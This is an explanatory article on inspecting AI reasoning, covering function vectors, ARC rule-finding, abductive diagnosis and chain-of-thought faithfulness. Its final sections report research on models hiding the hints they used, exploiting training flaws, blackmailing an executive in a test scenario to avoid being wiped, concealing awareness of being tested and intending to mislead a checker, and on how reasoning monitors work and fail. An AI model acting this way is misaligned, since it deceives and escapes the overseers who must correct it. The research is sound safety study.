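Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the function-vector heads reduced it badly. Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two groups using "in-context learning" to mean different things.

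The two mechanisms may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started as induction heads, but none turned into induction heads later.

A function vector passes the causal part of the inspection test, but it reveals less about the rule than it seems to. The models had already learned the capitals in training, so the examples may only have selected a familiar relation. The researchers also supplied the label "give the capital" themselves, and a vector for "give the largest city" would produce the same answers for France, Japan and Peru, though not for Australia. The largest of the twelve models had only seven billion weights.

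### Right answers from the wrong rule

Puzzles with unfamiliar rules make it harder for a model to rely on a relation it learned in training. François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1) in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. A model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with one arbitrary digit for each colour. ConceptARC is a simpler set based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

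Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to solve all 480 ConceptARC test grids and to state the rule in words. The team classified each rule as intended, as unintended if it fitted the examples in a way the puzzle's designers hadn't meant, or as wrong if it didn't fit them. Classifying rules takes judgment, but when four members worked independently on a sample, any two agreed on about 85% of the rules. Rules from an earlier study with human participants provided a comparison:

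| | Correct grids | Of these: intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| People | 73% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

o3 produced correct grids slightly more often than people did, but more than a quarter of its correct grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong. In one task, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the rarest digits, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. In another, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. That rule also fitted every example, but it produced the wrong grid for the test.

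The comparison with people isn't quite fair. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have sorted the colours by number, and the human percentages leave out the 19% of rules that the team couldn't classify. The models are also from 2025, but the problem isn't limited to old models, since any rule that fits the examples can give the right answer on a test grid that doesn't distinguish it from the intended rule.

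A wrong grid also doesn't always mean that the model missed the rule. When o3 saw pictures instead of digits, it solved only 29.2% of the test grids but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often failed to apply a rule it had found, partly because it misjudged the size of the grid.

All of this depends on the rules the models stated. In over 90% of cases, the rule matched the grid the model produced, but this shows only that the rule could have led to the grid. The rules also varied between attempts. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test cases three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of them.

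### Rules that an observer can run

Some systems solve grid puzzles by writing a program that turns the input grid into the output grid and then running it, while others produce the answer directly. An observer can read the program, run it on new cases and find where it fails. In a number sequence, for example, the program "output = 2 × last number" gives 16 after 8 and 16,000 after 8,000, whereas a system that answers "16" directly gives the observer only one result to examine.

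*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested both abilities on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Besides solving the usual test grid, five models had to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a program, judge whether new input-output pairs follow it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. The models solved 63% to 89% of the test grids, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58% of the tasks. Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass them all 59% of the time.

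A follow-up shows the advantage of a program more clearly. Beger, Yi and Mitchell tried more cases of 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests. Its programs still passed after up to 10,000 additional cases. But when GPT-5.4 repeated the other tests on new material, ten times per task, it failed at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks. A program does the same thing every time, but a model that answers directly has to apply the rule afresh and can make a mistake.

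However, a program reveals the system's rule only if the system runs the program to get its answer. The models in this study often wrote a correct program and then gave a direct answer that contradicted it. When the program was right and the direct answer wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected here, because a correct program and a wrong answer disagree almost by definition, but it still shows that a program the model doesn't run is not a reliable guide to its direct answers. An auditor could inspect the insurance assistant's rule by reading it if the assistant wrote "crushed corner means fall" as code and the software applied that code to every claim. If the assistant wrote the code only when she asked for it, she would still have to test whether its decisions follow it.

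Several rules can fit the same examples, so whether a program counts as correct depends on which rule someone chose. In one ARC task, the examples are three-by-three grids with one grey cell in each row, and the position of that cell determines the row's colour. One published program for generating new cases keeps to this format, while another allows wider grids and divides each row into three regions. Both fit the examples. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested the models' programs on new cases from the broader set of generators, accuracy fell to about 3%. The programs may have captured the examples but generalised differently from the person who wrote the generators.

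### What an ARC score leaves open

Beger, Yi and Mitchell note that leading models had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1 by 2026, by which time its successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3, had been released. The five models in their study passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new ARC-style puzzles. Most of the models ran at low reasoning effort, so these figures probably understate what they can do.

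Beger and colleagues also found that scores can fall when the digits are replaced with symbols such as "!" and "&", though the rules stay the same. On the public evaluation tasks, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, an older model, fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect the model had adapted too closely to the digits and may have relied on rules about numbers. It may also read rows of punctuation less accurately, which would be a failure of perception.

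A larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), made wrong rules easier to detect by testing models on ten grids per task. It used 1,600 newly generated tasks, each with three examples. The best of the open-weight language models tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%. Using a single test grid per task would therefore have overstated how often the model could apply a rule reliably. But the result doesn't show whether the model found a wrong rule that sometimes gives the right answer or made mistakes in applying the right one.

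More examples should help by eliminating other possible rules. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the same tasks. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the tasks with three examples per task, and in 58% with 24 examples. Some of this gain may come from the extra training rather than from better evidence about the rules.

They also looked for the rules inside the language models, several of which are much larger than those in the work on function vectors. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations after the third example in tasks that call for operations such as recolouring or moving objects. In the middle layers, activations for two tasks with the same operation were closer together than activations for two tasks with different operations 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if activations did not depend on the operation. The figure was still 72% when the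 researchers compared only tasks whose grids looked similar. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar trend.

The model's activations therefore seem to reflect what kind of change a task involves, such as recolouring. But a rule also specifies which objects to change, and this is often the harder part. Activations grouped tasks much less clearly by how the rule selects its objects (58%). Mondorf and colleagues didn't change the activations, so they can't say whether the model uses this information.

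### Testing one rule against another

To inspect an induction, an observer needs to know which rule the system holds and which rivals it has rejected, and she has to predict its behaviour on cases where they differ. Suppose nearly all the boxes with crushed corners in the insurer's files had passed through the same depot. The assistant may have learned that crushed corners indicate a fall, or that boxes from this depot tend to fall. Both rules fit the files, but they make different predictions about two kinds of new claim:

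| New claim | If the assistant goes by the corner | If it goes by the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed box from another depot | Fall | No fall |
| Intact box from this depot | No fall | Fall |

An auditor who writes down these predictions before running the claims can tell the two rules apart from the outputs alone. If the assistant answers "fall" in both cases, it may combine the two rules. With access to the weights, she could also check whether changing the depot in the activations changes the answer. Or she could try to extract a function vector from the old claims, add it to a run with no examples, and see which column of the table the answers match. Nobody has shown that this works for a rule as loose as this one.

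The hypotheses a system rejected are the hardest part of its inductive reasoning to observe. A system that searches through programs can log every candidate and the case that eliminated it. A language model that answers directly produces no such record, and neither function vectors nor the groupings in Qwen3.5-27B show whether it ever represented an alternative. The auditor has to propose the alternatives herself, and her test can't rule out one she hasn't thought of, such as that one courier happened to deliver most of the damaged boxes.

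## Abductive reasoning

The insurer's files support a rule about crushed boxes in general, but the assistant still has to work out what happened to this one. Its guess that the box fell is an abduction. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) gave this kind of inference its logical form. Applied to the lamp, it goes like this:

- The lamp has arrived broken in a crushed box, which is surprising.
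- If the box had fallen, this would be no surprise.
- So there is reason to suspect that the box fell.

The conclusion is deliberately weak because, for Peirce, abduction only suggests that something may be so. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example: all the things that were in the bag are white, these balls are white, therefore these balls were in the bag. This conclusion could be wrong, since the balls might have come from somewhere else.

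Abduction has two parts, generating hypotheses and choosing the best one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, points out that Peirce described abduction sometimes as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. Most scholars think he mainly meant forming one. Gilbert Harman's "inference to the best explanation" (1965) is mainly about choosing. A person accepts a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Peter Lipton later combined forming and choosing into a two-stage process, and the survey adopts his version.

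Philosophers disagree about whether abduction and induction are distinct, and some treat one as a special case of the other. In practice, they differ in how an auditor can check their conclusions. Induction produces a rule, which the auditor can test on new boxes. If a system infers by abduction that a box fell last Tuesday, and nobody saw it fall, the auditor can only look for further traces of the fall, such as a damage report from the depot.

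### A diagnosis with numbers

Probability theory offers a way to choose between hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis H after an observation O is:

- P(H | O) = P(H) × P(O | H) / P(O)

P(O) is the same for every hypothesis, so the best one has the highest P(H) × P(O | H). The first factor is how probable the hypothesis was before the observation, and the second is how strongly it predicts the observation.

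Suppose a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain under her right ribs, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is high and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. A doctor considers three causes, one of them preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Hypothesis | P(H) | P(O given H) | Product | Share of total |
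|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | 4% | 5% | 0.2% | 90% |
| Gallbladder disease | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 9% |
| Stomach infection | 10% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.5% |

A stomach infection was the most probable cause at the start, but it drops to last place because it would rarely produce these findings. The result also depends heavily on the blood pressure. If the blood pressure were normal, the findings might have a probability of 0.1% under preeclampsia and 20% under gallbladder disease, which would make gallbladder disease 50 times as probable as preeclampsia.

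The usual objection is that the formula doesn't supply the hypotheses. If the real cause is a rare liver disease that the doctor didn't think of, the three shares still add up to 100% and preeclampsia still gets 90%. Bayesian updating can replace much of the work of choosing between hypotheses, but someone has to generate them first.

### How well models generate and choose

Salimi and colleagues measured the two parts separately on DDXPlus, a dataset of patient cases covering 49 diseases. When GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses from a list, it put the right one in its top three in 98.7% of cases. When it had to generate the diagnoses itself, this fell to 63%. The second test was harsher in one respect, because another model had to accept each answer as a strict match for the disease, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 36 points. The survey found no such clear gap on everyday situations,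 where the strongest models often wrote good explanations unaided.

Comparisons with other forms of reasoning are less reliable. Salimi and colleagues pooled published results from three studies and found a median accuracy of 80% for deduction, 42.5% for abduction and 29% for induction. The datasets differed, so some of the variation in accuracy may come from harder questions.

Abe and colleagues controlled for this by building both kinds of problem from the same material. They combined 27 sets of terms, such as "balls", "are white" and "were in the bag", with eight patterns to get 216 abductive problems, and then made 216 deductive ones by swapping the observation and the hypothesis. The model could choose a hypothesis, its negation, or "neither". The two strongest models scored:

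| | Abduction | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 42% | 72% |
| GPT-4, eight examples | 29% | 96% |
| Llama 3 70B, no examples | 37% | 53% |
| Llama 3 70B, eight examples | 75% | 85% |

GPT-4 would have done better on the abduction problems by always answering "neither", which was correct for half of them. Without examples, it never gave that answer when it was correct. But the problems were unusual. In one pattern, the premises are that everything white was in the bag and that these balls are white. This guarantees that the balls were in the bag but doesn't explain why they are white, so "neither" is marked as correct. A model that picks the hypothesis here has made a valid deduction when the task was to find an explanation. The models may therefore have scored low because they confused the two tasks, rather than because they are bad at finding explanations. The models are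 also several generations old, and they had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

### Two ways to reach the same diagnosis

Two systems could both diagnose the pregnant woman with preeclampsia but reach the diagnosis differently. One weighs the three hypotheses as in the table. The other has learned that pregnancy and high blood pressure usually go with the word "preeclampsia", and it considers nothing else. How could an observer tell them apart?

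She could change only the blood pressure, making it normal. The system that weighs hypotheses should then switch to gallbladder disease. The pattern matcher may stick with preeclampsia, but it may also switch if it has learned a second pattern for pregnant women with normal blood pressure. Switching is therefore only weak evidence that a system is weighing the alternatives properly, but failing to switch is good evidence that it isn't.

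*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 5,383 pairs of cases built from DDXPlus. The second case in each pair keeps most of the first but replaces the deciding evidence, so that a competing disease becomes the right diagnosis. Of the pairs whose first case it diagnosed correctly, GPT-5 repeated that diagnosis on the second case in 52%, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-5 did change its diagnosis, it either switched to the correct one (only about 29% of the pairs) or named a third disease.

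Physicians who reviewed 1,500 of the pairs accepted 96% of them, so bad test cases can't explain most of these failures. The cases were unusually hard, though, because the researchers picked ones where the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable. GPT-5 got only 54% of the unaltered cases right.

Three models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether each altered case pointed to its new diagnosis, and a pair was included only if at least two of them said it did. So for every included pair, at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had accepted the new diagnosis when it was named. This fits the gap in the survey between choosing an explanation and generating one.

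Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models develop stronger expectations and so are more likely to miss contrary evidence. Their figures only partly support this. GPT-5 had a high rate of repeated diagnoses, but it also got both cases right more often than any other single model they tested.

### Looking for the alternatives inside

With access to the activations, an observer can look for the rival hypotheses directly. But the contrast between weighing and matching is less sharp inside a network than it sounds. If the findings o₁, o₂ and so on are independent of one another once the disease is known, the Bayesian score can be written as a sum:

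- log P(H) + log P(o₁ | H) + log P(o₂ | H) + …

A network that adds up contributions from each symptom for each disease could be computing this sum. It would appear to be matching several patterns in parallel, but if the contributions had the right sizes, it would also be weighing the hypotheses. An observer therefore needs to check whether the network represents the competing hypotheses at all, whether each finding has the right influence, and whether a competitor takes over when the leading hypothesis is weakened.

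In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of the pregnant woman and had it choose one more symptom to ask her about. The model answered "visual disturbances", a warning sign of preeclampsia. The word "preeclampsia" wasn't in the prompt, but an attribution graph showed features for it. Features for the pregnancy contributed most to these preeclampsia features, followed by features for the blood pressure. The preeclampsia features in turn activated features for symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

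The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for preeclampsia's symptoms switched off, and the model's most likely question became whether the woman had a reduced appetite, which is common in gallbladder disease. The unstated diagnosis had therefore influenced the question, and a second hypothesis was available to replace it.

This rules out the simplest pattern matcher, which would have no alternative diagnosis to give. It doesn't show that the model weighed the two hypotheses well, because a weaker pattern would also take over once the stronger one was gone. Suppressing only the blood pressure features would be a more informative test, since a system that weighs the evidence should then shift somewhat towards gallbladder disease.

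In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model chose to ask about chest pain, which helps distinguish heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But his listed symptoms gave only weak input to the features for coronary disease, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis. It may just have favored the more dangerous disease. All of these were textbook cases, which the researchers present as a proof of concept.

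Salimi and colleagues surveyed work up to February 2026 and found little research on how models carry out abduction internally. They list three open questions: which attention heads are active when a model generates hypotheses and when it evaluates them, which circuits distinguish abduction from other inference, and how models represent and compare rival hypotheses.

Two later papers bear on the last question without settling it. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) gave models the same evidence word for word but changed the causal claim being tested. The evidence consisted of diagnostic checks on causal claims, not medical tests. They could partly decode, from an activation near the end of the network, whether the evidence favoured the claim, challenged it, left it unresolved or concerned a different claim. They classified both versions correctly for 18 to 21 of 49 pairs,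 compared with about three expected from guessing among the four labels. Some information about how evidence bears on a hypothesis can therefore be decoded, but this does not show that the model uses it.

A hypothesis can also be present inside a model and never reach the answer. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined models that almost never reported pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays that showed one. Linear probes still detected it, scoring 0.72 to 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The signal was clearest in early layers of the failing models and faded towards the output, whereas it was strongest in late layers of models that could make the diagnosis. These scores are modest, and a probe might partly be detecting something that often accompanies a collapsed lung, such as a chest drain. But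 if the probes are detecting the collapsed lung itself, an auditor who found a rival diagnosis in an early layer couldn't assume that the model compared it with the others.

### Showing the hypotheses to the user

Designers can also build a system that shows its hypotheses to the user. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes tools that give evidence for and against each hypothesis instead of recommending one. If a doctor suggests gallbladder disease, such a tool might list the pain and liver enzymes as evidence for it and the blood pressure as evidence against it, then list the evidence for and against preeclampsia. Miller argues that this matches how people reason abductively, and that a recommendation makes them fixate on one answer.

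The experiments Miller cites support his criticism of recommendations better than they support his alternative. In work by Buçinca and colleagues, explanations didn't stop people from following wrong advice, and sometimes made them more likely to do so. Making people decide before they saw the advice helped slightly, but didn't significantly improve their overall performance, and they liked this approach least. Miller reports that all but three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred an adviser who works as he proposes, which shows that the idea is attractive but not that it leads to better decisions.

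*Diagrammatization* (Lim, Cahaly and colleagues, 2023) presents DiagramNet, a working system that diagnoses heart disease from recorded heart sounds. Different valve diseases produce murmurs whose loudness changes in different ways. The murmur of a narrowed aortic valve, for example, typically swells and then fades. For each disease on a fixed list, the system fits the expected loudness shape to the recording and scores how well it matches, and the user sees the shapes drawn over the sound. In a qualitative study, medical students found these diagrams more clinically sound, useful and convincing than saliency maps. The study compared students' opinions of the explanations and did not test whether the explanations helped them catch the system's mistakes.

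The hypotheses a system displays may not be the ones it used. This matters more for DiagramNet, which Lim and colleagues say reveals its true decision process, than for Miller's design, where the person makes the decision and the evidence only has to be accurate. The claim about DiagramNet is more plausible than most because the system scores the shapes as part of reaching its diagnosis instead of drawing them afterwards. An auditor could test the claim by altering the fit of one shape and checking whether the diagnosis changes accordingly.

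*MedEinst* includes an agent whose scores for candidate diseases may not explain its final diagnosis. The agent raises a disease's score for findings that match and lowers it for findings that conflict or are missing. A language model then makes the final diagnosis, but it also receives the agent's first impressions and similar past cases. A first impression could therefore determine the diagnosis even when the table of scores a user reads is accurate.

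The insurer could avoid this by having ordinary code pay or refuse based on the highest-scoring cause on the list. An auditor could then inspect the choice, although the scores would still come from the model. She would also need to know which causes the list left out. If it contains only a fall and thin padding, she can add "the lamp was broken before packing" and run the scoring again. If the new cause scores highest, the assistant was able to rank the better explanation first but had failed to generate it.

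## Written reasoning as evidence of the reasoning behind it

Most current language models write out some reasoning before they answer. If the insurance assistant does so, its chain of thought might contain the 14-day rule, a lesson from old claims and the possible causes of the broken lamp. An auditor could read all of this in the logs, without a probe or a lens. The argument for treating the text as a record of the model's reasoning goes like this:

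1. Hard tasks need more serial steps than one pass through the network allows.
2. The model keeps its intermediate results in the text it writes.
3. The text means what it says.
4. Therefore reading the text reveals the reasoning.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) defend a weaker version in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They claim that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. They accept that it may leave out some reasoning, since a model might write only harmless-looking steps and do the incriminating ones in its activations. They want automated monitors to read the chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, and a monitor can be useful even if it misses some cases.

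### Why hard tasks need written steps

In a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down. Layer 41 can use what layer 40 computed for an earlier token, but layer 10 can't. In a model with 64 layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can therefore span at most 64 layers, even if the input is 100,000 tokens long. Writing a token gets around this limit, because the token enters the network again at the first layer. For a model with L layers that writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain is:

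- without the written text: L layers
- with the written text: L × (T + 1) layers

With 64 layers and 1,000 tokens, the limit rises from 64 to about 64,000.

The first premise therefore holds for long enough chains, but it's unclear how hard a task has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 worked out 21, 42 and 49 in a single pass, so short chains don't need to be written out. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to need written reasoning as models get better at reasoning in their activations. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Planning and concealing sabotage probably does, but an assistant that has learned to refuse claims from one depot can do so without a long chain of steps.

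The limit also depends on the architecture. Wang and Reid ran the looped model Huginn with 16 repetitions of its core, or 68 layers, but its user can choose a higher number, and 100 repetitions would take a pass through 404 layers. A developer can thus add serial steps without adding text. Korbak and colleagues warn that such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

The Jacobian lens still works on looped models, so reasoning in activations isn't necessarily hidden from everyone. But an observer needs the weights to use the lens, and the results can depend on how its readings are measured. Two of Wang and Reid's results, based on a simple count of the lens's top eight words, disappeared when they used a more careful measure.

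### What the text holds

The best evidence for the second premise is the J-space ablation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which lowered Claude's scores on school mathematics much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. It is weaker evidence for the first premise. Since the ablation lowered the score for direct answers, the intact model must have been getting some of those problems right without needing written steps.

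However, a model also keeps intermediate results outside the text, in its activations. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 entries carries at most about 17 bits, while the activations behind it contain thousands of numbers. These activations stay in the cache, where the model can use them at higher layers when it processes later tokens. When the assistant writes "the padding looks thin", the activations at those words may also contain a suspicion about the customer that the assistant never writes down.

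Models also write down things they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training, or "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Such remarks have helped researchers catch misbehaviour. But nobody knows how many of them the models needed for the task and how many were habit. Further training could remove a habit, and a penalty for long reasoning might be enough to do it.

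### Whether the text means what it says

Models learn to write from human text, so at first they use words roughly as people do. Later training often rewards only the final answer, and the language of the reasoning can drift from ordinary usage. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared far more often than expected in some models' reasoning, often with several meanings that were hard to interpret.

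An account written in ordinary language can also be false. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while a parallel path used the 6 and 9 to work out the last digit, 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

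The model's account was false, but the model gave it after answering, and the sum was easy enough to do in a single pass. The case is therefore good evidence against trusting a model's explanations of its own arithmetic, but weaker evidence about text that a model uses to work something out.

Anthropic tested reasoning written before the answer in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers slipped hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the model used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. One group of hints gave the model the answer improperly, for example through unauthorised access to a system.

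| Share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All hints | 25% | 39% |
| Improperly obtained answers | 41% | 19% |

The unfaithful texts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Training Claude on harder problems raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they acknowledged using the hint in under 2% of cases. They often constructed an argument for the wrong answer instead.

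*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning also occurs on ordinary questions without planted hints, though at fairly low rates.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test confuses leaving something out with giving a false account, because nobody should expect a step-by-step explanation to capture all of a network's computation. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help an auditor much if the missing factor decided the claim.

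The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer open models alongside R1 and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. R1 scored 74.8% when a Claude Sonnet model judged its reasoning and 94.8% with a second scoring method. The larger of two OLMo models scored 24 points higher than the smaller under the first method and eight points lower under the second. Readers therefore need to know which hints and scoring method were used to interpret a model's faithfulness rate.

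### METR's reply

A model that can understand "the answer is A" in a single pass doesn't need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) therefore tests the argument in cases where its first premise holds. The researchers wrote 131 clues, some of which took work to decipher, such as one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. They attached the clues to mathematics questions that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly meant that it had used the clue.

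To find out which clues needed written reasoning, the researchers asked the models to solve each clue without any and estimated the probability of a right answer. They then examined 21,272 runs with clues for which that probability was 1% or less. Only three were plausibly cases where the model neither mentioned the clue nor showed its working.

This strongly supports reading the text when a task requires written reasoning, but METR's standard is lenient. A model passes if it shows the calculation, even if it claims that the numbers came to it in a dream. When METR instead required models to admit using the clue, they did so unreliably, even on complex clues. An auditor of the insurance assistant might likewise follow how it arrived at a refund of €80 without learning where it got the lamp's price.

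METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. OpenAI's o3 was given the question, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. The detection rate was still about 99% for clues that models could understand in a single pass, which they often failed to mention.

The choice of questions may have made the detector's task easier. The runs with clues used questions the model could never solve unaided, while the other runs used questions it could sometimes solve, so a correct answer to a very hard question may have looked suspicious in itself. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The results held up under modest attempts to make the models obscure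 their reasoning.

Even a detector this good would produce mostly false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. Suppose one run in 1,000 involves a hidden clue. Among a million runs, the detector would catch about 993 of the 1,000 real cases and wrongly flag about 38,000 others, so only one flag in 39 would be correct. As Korbak and colleagues point out, this can be acceptable if a flag leads only to a low-effort response, such as having the model try again. The error rate would be too high for a flag to count as proof of wrongdoing.

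### Measuring what a sentence does

The hint experiments check what the text mentions. Resampling measures which parts of the text affect the answer, by deleting the text from a chosen sentence onwards and having the model write it again many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, generated 100 continuations with a given sentence S in place and 100 without it. From the second group they kept only those that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

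- importance of S = D_KL(answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. If the insurance assistant pays 80% of the time after writing "the box probably fell", but 30% of the time after writing something else in its place, the sentence's importance is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

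Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-weight model, averaging 144 sentences each. Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered more than sentences in which it calculated. One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits and got 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13 the model started to convert the number to decimal, and from then on its continuations were much more likely to reach 19. An older method, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, missed this turning point because the model hadn't done the calculation at that point.

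A sentence can seem unimportant in this test because the model makes the same point again later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until that point no longer appeared anywhere in the rest of the text. They used a fictional scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the executive and write sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

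In four open models, removing statements about self-preservation barely changed the decision, even though anyone reading such a statement would take it for the motive. These statements were also the easiest kind to remove. Their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of two to four percentage points in a choice between two equally likely outcomes. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues caution that this is a null result about the sentences. A drive for self-preservation could still be present in the activations, whether or not the model writes about it.

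They also found a problem with changing a step by hand, the simplest way to test written reasoning. Sentences written by hand to discourage blackmail had little effect on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated blackmail altogether. The model often ignored or overrode text that it would not plausibly have written. An auditor who changes "thin padding" to "a fall" in the assistant's notes and sees no change in the decision might wrongly conclude that the notes don't matter. She should resample until the model writes "a fall" itself.

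### How an unmentioned factor can work through the text

Resampling also helps explain the hint experiments. Macar and colleagues chose 40 questions where a professor's hint made a wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

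The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as Macar and colleagues copied more of the text, without a jump at any one sentence. With the hint present, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, so it was probably reconsidering less. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the text is part of a real reasoning process that the hint biases at many small choices, such as which fact to recall. This is more plausible here than the idea that the text is a cover story for a decision already made, because the copied text still pushed the model towards the wrong answer after the hint was removed. An auditor may therefore find no lie in such a text, even though the hint biased the reasoning.

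She may be able to find the bias by comparing many texts. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. Each résumé was tested with a name suggesting a Black woman and one suggesting a White man, and was otherwise unchanged. Models almost never mention race or gender in such reasoning, but the name changed how often the model gave particular reasons, such as that the candidate was overqualified. On average across eight résumés, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, though the result was significant for only five of them. The insurer's auditor could make the same kind of comparison with 500 runs on each of two claims that differ only in the depot.

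### Monitorability in late 2026

Anthropic found a similar gap between what a model writes and what it represents while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. The Decoder reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, these sentences indicated at rates above 5% that the model recognized it was being tested, while in most of them it said so in writing at rates near zero. In a blackmail scenario, the model declined for ethical reasons and did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions suggested that the model intended to mislead a checker, an intention missing from its written reasoning.

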